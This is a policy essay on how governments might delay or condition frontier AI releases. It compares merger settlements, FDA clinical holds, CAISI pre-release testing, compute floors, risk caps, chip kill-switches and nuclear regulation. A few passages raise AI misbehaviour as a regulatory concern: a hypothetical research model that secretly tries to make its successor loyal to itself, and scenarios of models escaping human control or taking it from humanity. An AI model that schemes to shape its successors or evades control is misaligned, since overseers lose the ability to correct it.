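The two agencies counted 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, including two against deals that nobody had to report under the Act.

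| How the agency acted | FTC | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Sued without a settlement in place | 3 | 2 |
| Announced a settlement | 3 | 2 |
| Companies abandoned the deal during the investigation | 2 | 2 |
| Companies restructured the deal during the investigation | 0 | 4 |

By the time the agencies reported, judges had ruled on whether to stop the deal in only two of the five lawsuits. One judge blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves, and the companies abandoned the deal. Another refused to block the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. GTCR had already agreed to sell part of its own coatings business after the FTC sued. The Justice Department settled both of its lawsuits, and the FTC's third had not yet gone to trial.

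Most of the conditions followed from the law officials were enforcing, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The petrol-station company Couche-Tard, for example, had to sell 35 stations in places where it competed with its target, Giant Eagle. UnitedHealth agreed to sell at least 164 home-health and hospice locations before buying a rival. The conditions allowed these companies to merge while addressing the harm Congress had told officials to prevent.

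The FTC's settlement with the advertising company Omnicom went further. Omnicom was buying Interpublic for $13.5 billion, which would combine the third- and fourth-largest US agencies for buying advertising space. The FTC allowed the deal on condition that the combined company not coordinate to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. The FTC described this condition as a protection for competition, and it later obtained court-approved settlements from three other advertising agencies over alleged collusion, without a merger to delay. But Omnicom accepted a limit on how it handles politically sensitive business without the FTC ever having to prove its theory about Omnicom to a judge.

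Whether officials accept such bargains also depends on who is in office. Biden's antitrust officials distrusted settlements and often preferred to sue. According to *2025 HSR Report Shows Return of Consent Decrees* (2026), lawyers were telling clients by July 2026 that a negotiated remedy was again a practical way to complete a deal. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the 2025 figures cover the end of one administration and the first eight months of the next, so they understate the change.

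The public can examine only some of these bargains. When the Justice Department settles a merger case in court, a 1974 law requires it to publish the terms for comment and requires a judge to decide whether they serve the public interest. The FTC also takes comments but does not need a judge's approval. Neither procedure applies when a company quietly restructures its deal during an investigation. Akin's *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026) found that the agencies issued formal statements about only a fraction of the second-request investigations that ended in 2025.

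A settlement can still raise suspicion when its terms are public. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the Justice Department dismissed in July 2025, said publicly that lobbyists had secured the department's settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise over the objections of its antitrust staff. The department rejected his account.

### Why a company with a good case still settles

Suppose Larkfield wants to buy a chip designer, and the purchase is worth $2 billion to it. Officials object. A court case would last 200 days, each day of waiting would cost $1 million, and Larkfield's lawyers think it has a 90% chance of winning. Larkfield would do better to settle if the officials' condition costs less than

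(1 − *p*) × *V* + *c* × *T*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the value of the deal, *c* is the cost of a day's delay and *T* is the length of the case in days. The risk of losing is worth $200 million and the delay another $200 million, so Larkfield would accept a condition costing up to $400 million.

If Larkfield were certain to win, the first $200 million would disappear, but the second would remain because the company would still pay to avoid spending 200 days proving it was right. In that case, a quicker ruling would help Larkfield more than a sympathetic court.

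Merger officials also have reasons to settle. A trial takes up lawyers they need for other cases, and a defeat encourages the next company to fight. Having to sue therefore puts them in a weaker bargaining position than Commerce had in June, when Anthropic's models were already off the market and it was up to someone else to sue.

### Clinical holds

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA an application containing its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless officials impose a clinical hold. A hold can delay a planned trial or suspend one already under way. In a suspended trial, no new patients may join, and existing patients must stop receiving the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

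Officials may delay or suspend a drug trial only for listed reasons. They may do so in an early trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the company's information is misleading or insufficient to assess the danger. In later trials, they may also do so if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, officials must first try to resolve the problem with the company.

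To get a hold lifted, the company must correct the listed deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the FDA. The FDA has 30 days to answer the company's complete response, but if it misses that deadline the trial stays suspended, whereas a new trial can begin if the FDA does nothing. The company can appeal to more senior officials or an ombudsman inside the FDA. It could also try to sue, but the FDA would later decide whether to approve its drug.

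Researchers reviewed all 1,410 first applications that the FDA's main drug centre received in fiscal 2013. Officials had put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. The most common problems were with manufacturing and product quality.

Holds on cell and gene therapies can last longer. Bluebird Bio's gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, for example, spent about a year on hold, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. Clinical Leader (2024) described a study of 33 such holds from 2020 to 2022. About 80% had ended, after an average of 6.2 months, and some lasted more than 19 months. The researchers counted only holds that companies had announced publicly, so shorter and less serious ones may be missing.

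### When the company has to change the trial

Some holds don't require the company to change the trial's design. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a product whose impurities could harm patients. The company can purify the drug and then run the same trial with the same patients. If the only problem is a missing animal study, the company can supply it.

Other holds require the company to change its trial. If the FDA decides that the animal data do not support the proposed dose, a company that cannot afford another year of animal studies will lower the dose. The agency may also object, with good reason, to giving an unpredictable drug to all the volunteers at once. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody one after another, without waiting long enough to see how the first would react. All six became severely ill within hours and suffered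 organ failure.

In 2022 the Belgian company Celyad stopped a trial of a bowel cancer treatment after two patients died, and the FDA imposed a hold a few days later. The FDA lifted the hold after Celyad changed which patients could take part, according to BioSpace's *FDA Presses Play on Celyad and Pause on Beam for Cancer Candidates*. In the study of 33 cell and gene therapy holds, the FDA asked for changes to the trial plan more often than for any other remedy.

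One of the FDA's grounds for a hold explicitly concerns whom companies include in trials. If a disease is life-threatening and affects both sexes, officials may hold a trial that excludes patients who could have children only because the drug might harm their fertility or a future baby. The FDA added this ground in 2000 so that these patients, especially women, would not be shut out of trials. The rule may well be a good one, but it uses the power to delay a trial to decide who takes part.

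The number of holds understates this influence. An FDA official credited early conversations with companies for a recent fall in holds on biological products, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). A company that learns what officials want before it applies can design its trial accordingly and avoid a hold. The rules describe the FDA's comments as purely advisory unless they come with a hold, but companies know that the official giving the advice may be able to impose one.

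### Arm-twisting

The law professor Lars Noah called a stronger form of this pressure "administrative arm-twisting" in a 1997 article, *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority*. He used the term for cases in which an agency threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit until a company "voluntarily" does something the agency has no power to order. In 1995, for example, the industrial company Westinghouse needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval to buy the television network CBS, and it promised that CBS would broadcast three hours of educational children's programmes a week, more than any rule then required.

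Until 2007, the FDA had no general power to make a company keep studying a drug after approval, but it often obtained a promise of further studies before it approved the drug. Many of those studies were worth doing, and Congress then gave the FDA the power to require them.

These bargains are quicker than writing a rule and can suit the facts of one case. A company may also prefer making a promise to being refused. But judges enforce the limits Congress puts on an agency's powers only when someone sues, and a company that has just obtained its approval has little reason to sue. No court reviewed the conditions on which Commerce lifted its June order against Anthropic, which included a promise about future models.

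The Supreme Court has limited what regulators can demand in exchange for a permit. Coy Koontz owned 14.9 acres near Orlando, Florida, mostly wetland, and wanted to build on 3.7 of them. He offered to give up his right to develop the rest. The local water district said he could build on one acre instead, or build on all 3.7 if he also paid for work on public wetlands several miles away. Koontz refused both, and the district denied his permit.

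In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when officials ask for property in return for a land-use permit, the request must have an essential connection to the harm the building would do and be roughly proportionate to that harm. These tests apply even if officials deny the permit because the owner refused the request. By five votes to four, the Court also applied them to demands for money. Koontz had applied for his permit in 1994 and died before the Court ruled, so his son finished the case.

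Applied to AI, the two tests would separate reasonable requests from opportunistic ones. If a model can help someone make a virus, a requirement to remove virology papers from its training data is connected to that danger, but a demand that Larkfield supply free computing for unrelated government research is not. However, *Koontz* concerned land, and it protects owners from having to hand over property or money. A judge could decide that a filter takes nothing from Larkfield and that the ruling does not apply, so the demand for free computing would be a better test case.

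The government would also cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let officials require a pesticide company's safety data in exchange for permission to sell its products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin farmers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand something in return. A court would probably treat a model that can break into computer networks more like a pesticide than like raisins. Congress should not leave this to analogy, and could instead require in an AI law that every condition address the danger that triggered the delay and be proportionate to it.

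### Making a slow agency answer

A company can also suffer when officials give no answer. Congress often responds by setting a deadline, as it has for some nuclear reactor licences, but a deadline may do little unless the law states what happens when officials miss it. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had missed a 120-day deadline for deciding whether a county had misused job-training money. The Supreme Court held that the department could still try to recover the money, because Congress had not specified a consequence for missing the deadline.

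A company can ask a federal court to order a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Judges apply the TRAC factors, from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). The basic test is whether the agency's timing is reasonable, and a deadline set by Congress helps show what is reasonable. Judges also consider whether the delay threatens people's health or only their money, how badly it harms those waiting, and whether speeding up one decision would interfere with more important work. The company does not have to prove that the agency acted in bad faith.

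Companies that sue a regulator over delays often fail to get a faster decision. In 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the FDA had missed its legal deadline for deciding on generic drugs made by Barr Laboratories, but it declined to order the agency to move faster because this would have put Barr ahead of other applicants and delayed them. AI companies waiting for the same small group of government testers could expect a similar ruling.

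A company that sues over a delay and wins usually gets only an order requiring officials to decide, and they may then decide against it. A case can easily last longer than a 90-day hold. A company could not have brought such a suit against Commerce's June order, because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control law from the statute that allows these suits.

Approval by default is more effective because the company does not need a judge to make officials hurry. Under both the merger law and the FDA's rules, it may proceed after 30 days if officials have not acted. Officials who lack time can still refuse temporarily. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2023) warned the FDA's biologics centre not to use clinical holds to gain more time for reviewing a trial plan. It put the FDA's average at 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the five years before. Trials of new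 kinds of treatment also increased, so the rise in holds does not show that officials were using them to gain time. Merger officials are less able to do this because they must give a judge their reasons.

### Testing before release without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a framework for federal law published on 2 June, proposes a version of approval by default for frontier models. The most capable models would have to be tested at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The company would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the company could release the model without penalty.

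OpenAI wants the company to remain responsible for its decision to release a model. It also argues that good testing needs many kinds of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper, and that a fixed deadline lets companies keep improving a model from one version to the next. Under this proposal, CAISI would have little delay to bargain with, because it could not extend the wait and Larkfield could reject its advice and release the model anyway.

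Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed the framework for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her main objection, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), is that the requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks computing power would be less of a problem than building secure computer systems for classified work and hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

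Suppose CAISI can test one model every 30 days and Congress gives it 60 days to test each. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two in time and the other three go on sale untested. This could happen by chance, since competitors often release models within weeks of one another. A company with something to hide would also have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

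Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its work or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. With one 30-day extension, CAISI would finish a third model before the others went on sale. A renewable extension would bring back the bargaining problem, so Congress should fix its length and allow it only once.

The default also determines who gains from a weak agency, and a future Congress may not want the agency to do its job. Refusing to fund the new department would prolong the pause on training under the Sanders bill, while refusing to fund CAISI would let more models be released untested under OpenAI's proposal.

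Khan also worries about what happens when CAISI finishes on time and finds a serious danger. A bad report might frighten customers, and a company could be liable for severe harm that its model causes later. Those pressures may be enough for ordinary risks, but a lawsuit cannot undo an engineered epidemic or a model's escape from human control. She sees the value of having no single government censor between a company and its users, but thinks such a system removes the only sure way to block a dangerous release.

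CAISI would also have considerable influence even without a veto. OpenAI wants federal agencies to refuse to use frontier systems that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation, so a model released by default might be shut out of government contracts. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has already shown that it can take a model off the market by letter. If CAISI told Larkfield that its filter was too weak, Larkfield would have to consider whether another official might act on that advice. If Congress wanted CAISI's recommendations to remain advisory, it would have to restrict the department's power to take models off the market.

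Merger law offers a way to block dangerous releases without giving CAISI a veto. If tests revealed a grave danger, the government could ask a judge to block the release, and the company would have to wait a few days or weeks for an initial ruling. The government would have to prove the danger, and the company would get an answer by a set date. However, judges have little experience assessing AI models and would depend heavily on the same CAISI experts.

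The tests would come before public release, so they would not stop Larkfield from training a model or using it internally. OpenAI would cover internal use through periodic assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI, but those assessments would not impose a waiting period. OpenAI went further in its November statement, proposing mandatory safeguards at each new capability threshold.

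## Fixed limits on computing in place of case-by-case judgement

Merger officials, drug reviewers and CAISI's testers all examine one company's plans at a time, so each company can bargain with its reviewers. A legislature could instead set one limit for the whole industry, such as the share of its chips that a company may use to build better models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in early August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter, and proposes several such limits. The group, whose forecasting model Lifland used to test Anthropic's measures, calls its ideas tentative. The first three of its four options replace an official's opinion of a model with something an auditor can mostly count.

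### Four options for a company with 100,000 chips

Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips and uses half of them to answer customers' requests and half to build its next model. The first option is a pause, during which Larkfield could use its chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare ones idle, so it could not train a new model. Its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run the old one, and Larkfield might generate a large stock of training data before the pause began to use after it ended. The group regards the pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

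The second option sets two minimum shares, or floors. Larkfield would have to use at least 70% of its computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes.

| Use of Larkfield's chips | Before | Under the pause | Under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 50,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Research on more capable models | 50,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

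A training run that needs 50,000 chips for 90 days would take 900 days on 5,000 chips, with none left over for experiments. The real cut is somewhat smaller because safety research also produces ideas that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that these ideas are worth another 5% of computing, which is equivalent to Larkfield having 10,000 chips for capability research. Under a percentage limit, the number of chips allowed also grows with the company. If Larkfield bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 10,000 for capability research instead of 5,000.

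Larkfield would also have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from elsewhere. Otherwise a friendly customer could use Larkfield's model to write millions of practice problems and sell them back to the company.

Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. If Larkfield finished a model on 1 June, its researchers could not use it in their work until the following 1 March. Amodei's proposed waiting period is similar but much shorter. The public would probably get each new model before Larkfield's researchers did, which would reduce the danger of a company keeping the best AI to itself. The rule would slow progress less than the floors at first, and more once AI did most of the research. The group recommends either this rule or the floors.

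The nine-month rule requires more judgement than it seems to. An auditor would have to decide whether an engineer who asked the new model to fix some software was using it for AI research. One reader who replied to the post pointed out that the end of training is also hard to define, since companies keep adjusting a model after its main training run. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, Larkfield would have a reason to leave flaws unfixed. If no adjustment did, the company could declare a half-trained model finished in June and keep improving it until March.

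The fourth option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that Larkfield's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. Larkfield would try to persuade them that this risk is below a stated level by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The government would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates and require that average to stay under, for example, 1% a month.

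### What 1% a month adds up to

A company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would run a total risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

If three companies were each at the limit and their risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 30%. The AI Futures Project admits that its limit is "enormously high" and notes that the US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

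The group based the 1% limit on an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone. It supposes that companies working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. Good regulation might lower that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The group offers these figures only as an example, and says the government could tighten the limit if China regulated too.

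### Turning a uniform rule against one company

The group claims that a government could not use a compute rule to punish a company it disliked, because the rule would apply equally to every frontier company. A risk cap is easier to abuse. Suppose the cap is 1% a month, and one assessor puts Larkfield's risk at 0.8% and another at 1.4%. If the two estimates count equally, the average is 1.1% and Larkfield has to stop. If the first counts for 70%, the average is 0.98% and Larkfield can continue. The group would use the same weights for every company, but whoever chose the weights and the assessors could still decide a close case.

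It would also be very difficult to prove that an assessor was biased. If Larkfield's true risk were 3% a month, it would have a 69% chance of avoiding a disaster for a year, so a quiet year would be weak evidence of whose estimate was right. If an auditor falsely reported that Larkfield was using 12,000 chips for capability research when it was using 5,000, the company could produce its data-centre records. The AI Futures Project accepts that a company could bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute rule, but expects such corruption to be easier to catch.

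This is a good argument for counting chips, but someone still has to choose the percentages. Suppose Larkfield uses 50% of its chips for customers and its main rival uses 72%. A 70% floor on customer use would require no change from the rival, while Larkfield would have to move 20,000 chips to customer use. An official who knew both figures could choose 70% for that reason and defend it as neutral. The group also wants the government to measure how capable models are becoming and adjust the floors accordingly, so officials would have this opportunity repeatedly.

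Even so, a company would find it harder to win relief for itself alone. If Larkfield persuaded officials to lower the floor to 60%, every competitor would benefit without lobbying. Congress could limit officials' discretion further by writing the percentages and a formula for changing them into the statute, though a formula written in 2027 might not suit the models of 2029.

American health insurers have been subject to a fixed limit of this kind since 2011. They must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85% for large employers' plans, and refund customers if they spend less. The percentage has remained easy to check, but companies have fought over how it is calculated and who has to meet it. Regulators had to decide which expenses counted as improving quality, and insurance brokers lobbied to have their commissions left out of the calculation. In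 March 2011 the federal health department let insurers selling to individuals in Maine meet a 65% minimum instead, after one large insurer indicated that it might leave the state.

### Companies that would lose most

A uniform floor would hurt a company with few customers more than the market leader. Suppose Larkfield's customers need only 40,000 chips. If idle chips do not count towards the total, Larkfield can use about 57,000 chips, of which only about 2,900 can go to capability research. It must switch off the other 43,000 or cut its prices until customers use more of them. A rival of the same size with enough customers could still use the full 5,000 chips for capability research.

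A start-up with no customers could not meet the floor. One reader asked how the government would enforce the proposals on Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Congress might exempt small companies, but it would then need to decide how large a company could grow before losing the exemption.

Some careful companies would lose too. If Larkfield already used 20% of its chips for safety research that it kept secret, perhaps because it revealed how the company's best model was built, that research would not count towards the 25%. Larkfield would have to publish it, drop it or fit it into the remaining 5%. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), a companion article to IFP's August report, recommends avoiding any policy that systematically disadvantages more cautious companies.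 The floors could do that unless auditors agreed to keep some of the work secret.

The largest gap is that the government could limit companies' development of advanced AI without limiting its own. The AI Futures Project would apply the floors to frontier AI companies, so a government laboratory with its own 100,000 chips could use all of them to train a model unless Congress covered it as well.

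Officials could also favour a company by enforcing the rule unevenly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If inspectors ignored one company's breaches, its rivals probably could not make them act. Publishing every company's figures would at least let outsiders notice the breaches.

### Whether a safety floor directs development

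A requirement to use 25% of computing for safety research directs a company's work, because the government has chosen part of its research programme. Larkfield would still pick the projects and methods. The 70% floor also directs the company mildly, since it makes the company serve outsiders without specifying which ones.

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid having officials define safety research. Auditors would mainly check that Larkfield had published its code and results. If Larkfield used the 25,000 chips to find a better training method, it would pay for all the computing and its competitors would get the method free, so it would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work.

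Full publication, however, might discourage Larkfield's researchers from testing its real production systems, because that would reveal the company's secrets. Research on less realistic systems might be less useful. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that shows a model's architecture, under rules agreed in advance. Researchers could ask auditors to keep more material secret in individual cases. An auditor could do Larkfield a valuable favour by granting most of its requests and refusing its rival's.

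Adjusting the floor would also require someone to distinguish safety research from capability research. The group would start at about 5% and raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. It also considers an alternative that would direct development more overtly. Full publication would not be required, but auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much it improved the company's models.

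Forced publication also raises a legal problem. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, because publication would take their trade secrets without compensation. Larkfield would have a weaker claim if it could meet the floor with research that revealed no secrets, or by donating computing to safety charities, which the group would also allow.

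IFP is less sure that the government should influence how companies use their resources, and lists this as an open question. Fist and colleagues nevertheless want CAISI to write guidelines on how to balance capability and safety research, and on which kinds of capability research are less risky. A company could ignore these guidelines, but they would cover more of its engineering decisions than a 25% floor does.

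### Why the group would still rather judge risk

Despite its worries about abuse, the AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would work best if competent people ran it. One reason is that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and safety researchers have better AI to help them.

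The other reason is that slowing down is often the wrong remedy. Suppose Larkfield discovers that its research model has been secretly trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Larkfield could legally keep using that model on its 5,000 chips under the floors. A risk cap would force it to withdraw the model or find a convincing way to control it, because the assessors' estimate of the risk would rise sharply.

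A risk cap also rewards a company for making its systems safer. Larkfield might adopt a design that needs ten times as much computing but lets people follow the model's reasoning, because the lower assessed risk would let it continue. Under a compute limit, that design would use up Larkfield's small research allowance ten times faster. If Larkfield had strong evidence that a project was safe, the assessors could let it proceed at full speed, but the floors would slow it as much as a reckless project.

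A risk cap can treat a safe project differently from a dangerous one only if somebody judges which is which, and that person can be mistaken, biased or under pressure. The group itself expects companies to press assessors for lower risk estimates, and warns that a poorly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. It also notes that a cap on near-term risk might do little to encourage safety research whose benefits are far off.

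The group suggests starting with the simplest rules and moving towards risk assessment as the government becomes more capable. This is a sensible way to learn, but each step would give officials more discretion. A legislature that wanted its regulator only to slow AI development should require a new vote before the government moved from counting chips to judging risk.

### What law would allow a compute limit

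The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Charlie Sanders, a reader, replied that no law lets anyone do this. He argued that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. He thought that two older emergency laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act, wouldn't work either.

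His conclusion about IEEPA is probably right, but he overstated the February tariff ruling. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), only three justices refused to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) even argues that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous".

The part of the ruling that six justices joined gives him better support. The Court's official summary of it describes IEEPA's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A rule about how an American company divides its chips in Texas does not fit either description well. The government might argue that the company's foreign shareholders bring its chips within IEEPA, but that argument could apply to most large American companies.

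The wording of the Defense Production Act's allocation power, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, comes closer, but the limits on its use in civilian markets still apply.

Charlie Sanders also argued that a new law would come too late. He estimated that an agency needs 12 to 24 months to write a major rule, and that getting from a bill to an enforceable rule would take four to six years. The median estimates of the group's members put the full automation of coding between 2027 and 2030. Sanders noted that even after the Enron scandal, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He said the Dodd-Frank banking reforms took about 15 months after the financial collapse, but the president signed them 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

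Some of that time is avoidable. An agency may skip the usual comment period for "good cause", and in January 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the health department to do so when requiring vaccination for staff at hospitals the department funded. On the same day, the Court blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers because Congress had not clearly authorised it. A compute limit would therefore need clear authority more than a long rule-making process. Congress could also put the 70% floor in the statute, binding from a set date, without waiting for an agency to write a rule.

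Another reader, whom others in the discussion called Nathan, answered that Congress can pass a law within days in an emergency. Congress has done so before. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2020 it passed the first emergency spending bill for COVID-19 within two days of its introduction, and the president signed it the next day.

Emergency laws can give officials wide discretion, however. On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets, in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight and court review, and passed the law on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury said it would buy shares in banks instead, and by the end of the year it was lending to car makers. Those decisions may have been right, but few members of Congress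 can have expected them when they voted. Drafting a compute limit before an emergency would make it easier to keep the final law narrow.

### Auditors who can be shown the door

Each of the four options would need auditors inside the companies. One reader objected that the only working example of an auditor with employee-level access was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, at Anthropic. Anthropic gave that access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Companies may cooperate while an audit disrupts them little, then restrict access when an auditor is about to stop a training run.

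Bank regulation offers a model for compulsory audits. Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an agency able to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

Congress would have to write that act carefully, because the Constitution restricts searches of businesses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because a hotel must have the chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but AI may not qualify. A short, fixed period for objections would protect the company without giving it time to hide 20,000 chips' worth of work.

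Auditors may eventually be able to rely more on technology, for example by using a data centre's electricity consumption to infer whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. But Fist and colleagues report that no such method is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. They warn that, without better verification, slowing AI development could mean pausing it, because a pause is much easier to check than a slowdown of a given percentage.

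### Chips that stop for everyone

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a rule in *d/acc* that would leave officials even less to decide. He suggested building a switch into industrial AI chips, but not into ordinary laptops and phones. The switch would let the world reduce its available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin would first try making people legally liable for harm done by AI, and would turn to the switch only if that proved too weak.

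Each chip would keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no links to any military. A digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check, so a chip could confirm that all three were genuine. If any of the bodies refused to sign, every chip would stop when the week ended.

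The signatures would not name a particular chip or owner. If the three bodies signed to keep a military data centre running, Larkfield or a company in China could copy and use the same signatures. An official could try to get around this by secretly giving the signatures to a favourite. Buterin therefore suggests that each chip could also require mathematical proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep, so that nobody could run the chips on secret signatures.

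This removes the favouritism that remains possible under a percentage rule. The three bodies could not spare one company, approve one customer or ask for changes to a model in return for an early restart. Larkfield would also have little reason to pay for a restart that its rivals would get for free. The bodies could impose delays, but they would never hold the model weights or decide what anyone did with them. Any one of them could still refuse to sign until governments met some demand, though doing so would also stop its own members' computers.

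Stopping the chips would halt safe and dangerous uses alike. A hospital could keep using Larkfield's existing model under the AI Futures pause, but if the chips stopped, it would lose the model along with everyone else. Researchers would also lose the computers they needed to make the next model safe. The bodies could cut computing by 90% by signing in only one week out of ten, but a hospital needs the model every week. A shutdown this disruptive would be useful against an approaching catastrophe, but there would be almost no use for it when a model only needed another month of testing.

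Requiring signatures from all three bodies every week could also stop the chips worldwide by accident. If each body independently missed its deadline in 1% of weeks, at least one would miss it in about 3% of weeks, causing roughly three worldwide stoppages every two years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce accidental stoppages to about one every 65 years, but a single body could no longer stop a dangerous project.

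The switch would take years to become effective because data centres would still be full of older chips without it. Buterin calls it a stopgap, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He repeated his call for a "pause button" in December 2025 during the argument over halting data-centre construction, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

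He prefers a technical switch to a legal order partly because he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law. Once every industrial chip had the switch, a government could not make that exception during a crisis. But it would have to agree in advance to buy military computers that three outside organisations could turn off, and a government that wanted an exemption would refuse.

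## Nuclear regulation and the split of the Atomic Energy Commission

A government that restricts companies while developing the same technology itself has a conflict of interest. From 1954, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had this conflict because it made nuclear weapons, promoted private reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can stop a company from running a reactor but cannot order a company to build one. The law also lets it take over a plant in a few situations.

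### From monopoly to licences

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the U.S. Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society. Congress began by giving a five-member commission ownership of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and of nearly all the plants that made them. The Act also made a broad class of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

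The government monopoly lasted eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes its end mostly to foreign competition. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and one commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. Officials loosened their control because they wanted more reactors sooner. A government that held the most advanced AI might hand it to companies for the same reason, so government control might not keep AI development slow.

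### A commission that wanted reactors built

The 1954 Act required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commission had little experience with power reactors, so it judged each application separately.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. This type of reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, was unfamiliar at the time. The commission's outside safety experts reported that they lacked the information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commission refused to show the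 experts' report to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August it voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance explained that waiting for proof of safety "might delay a very important program".

Labour unions sued, arguing that once the company had spent heavily on the plant, officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the commission, holding that the law let it leave the final safety decision until the plant was finished. The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

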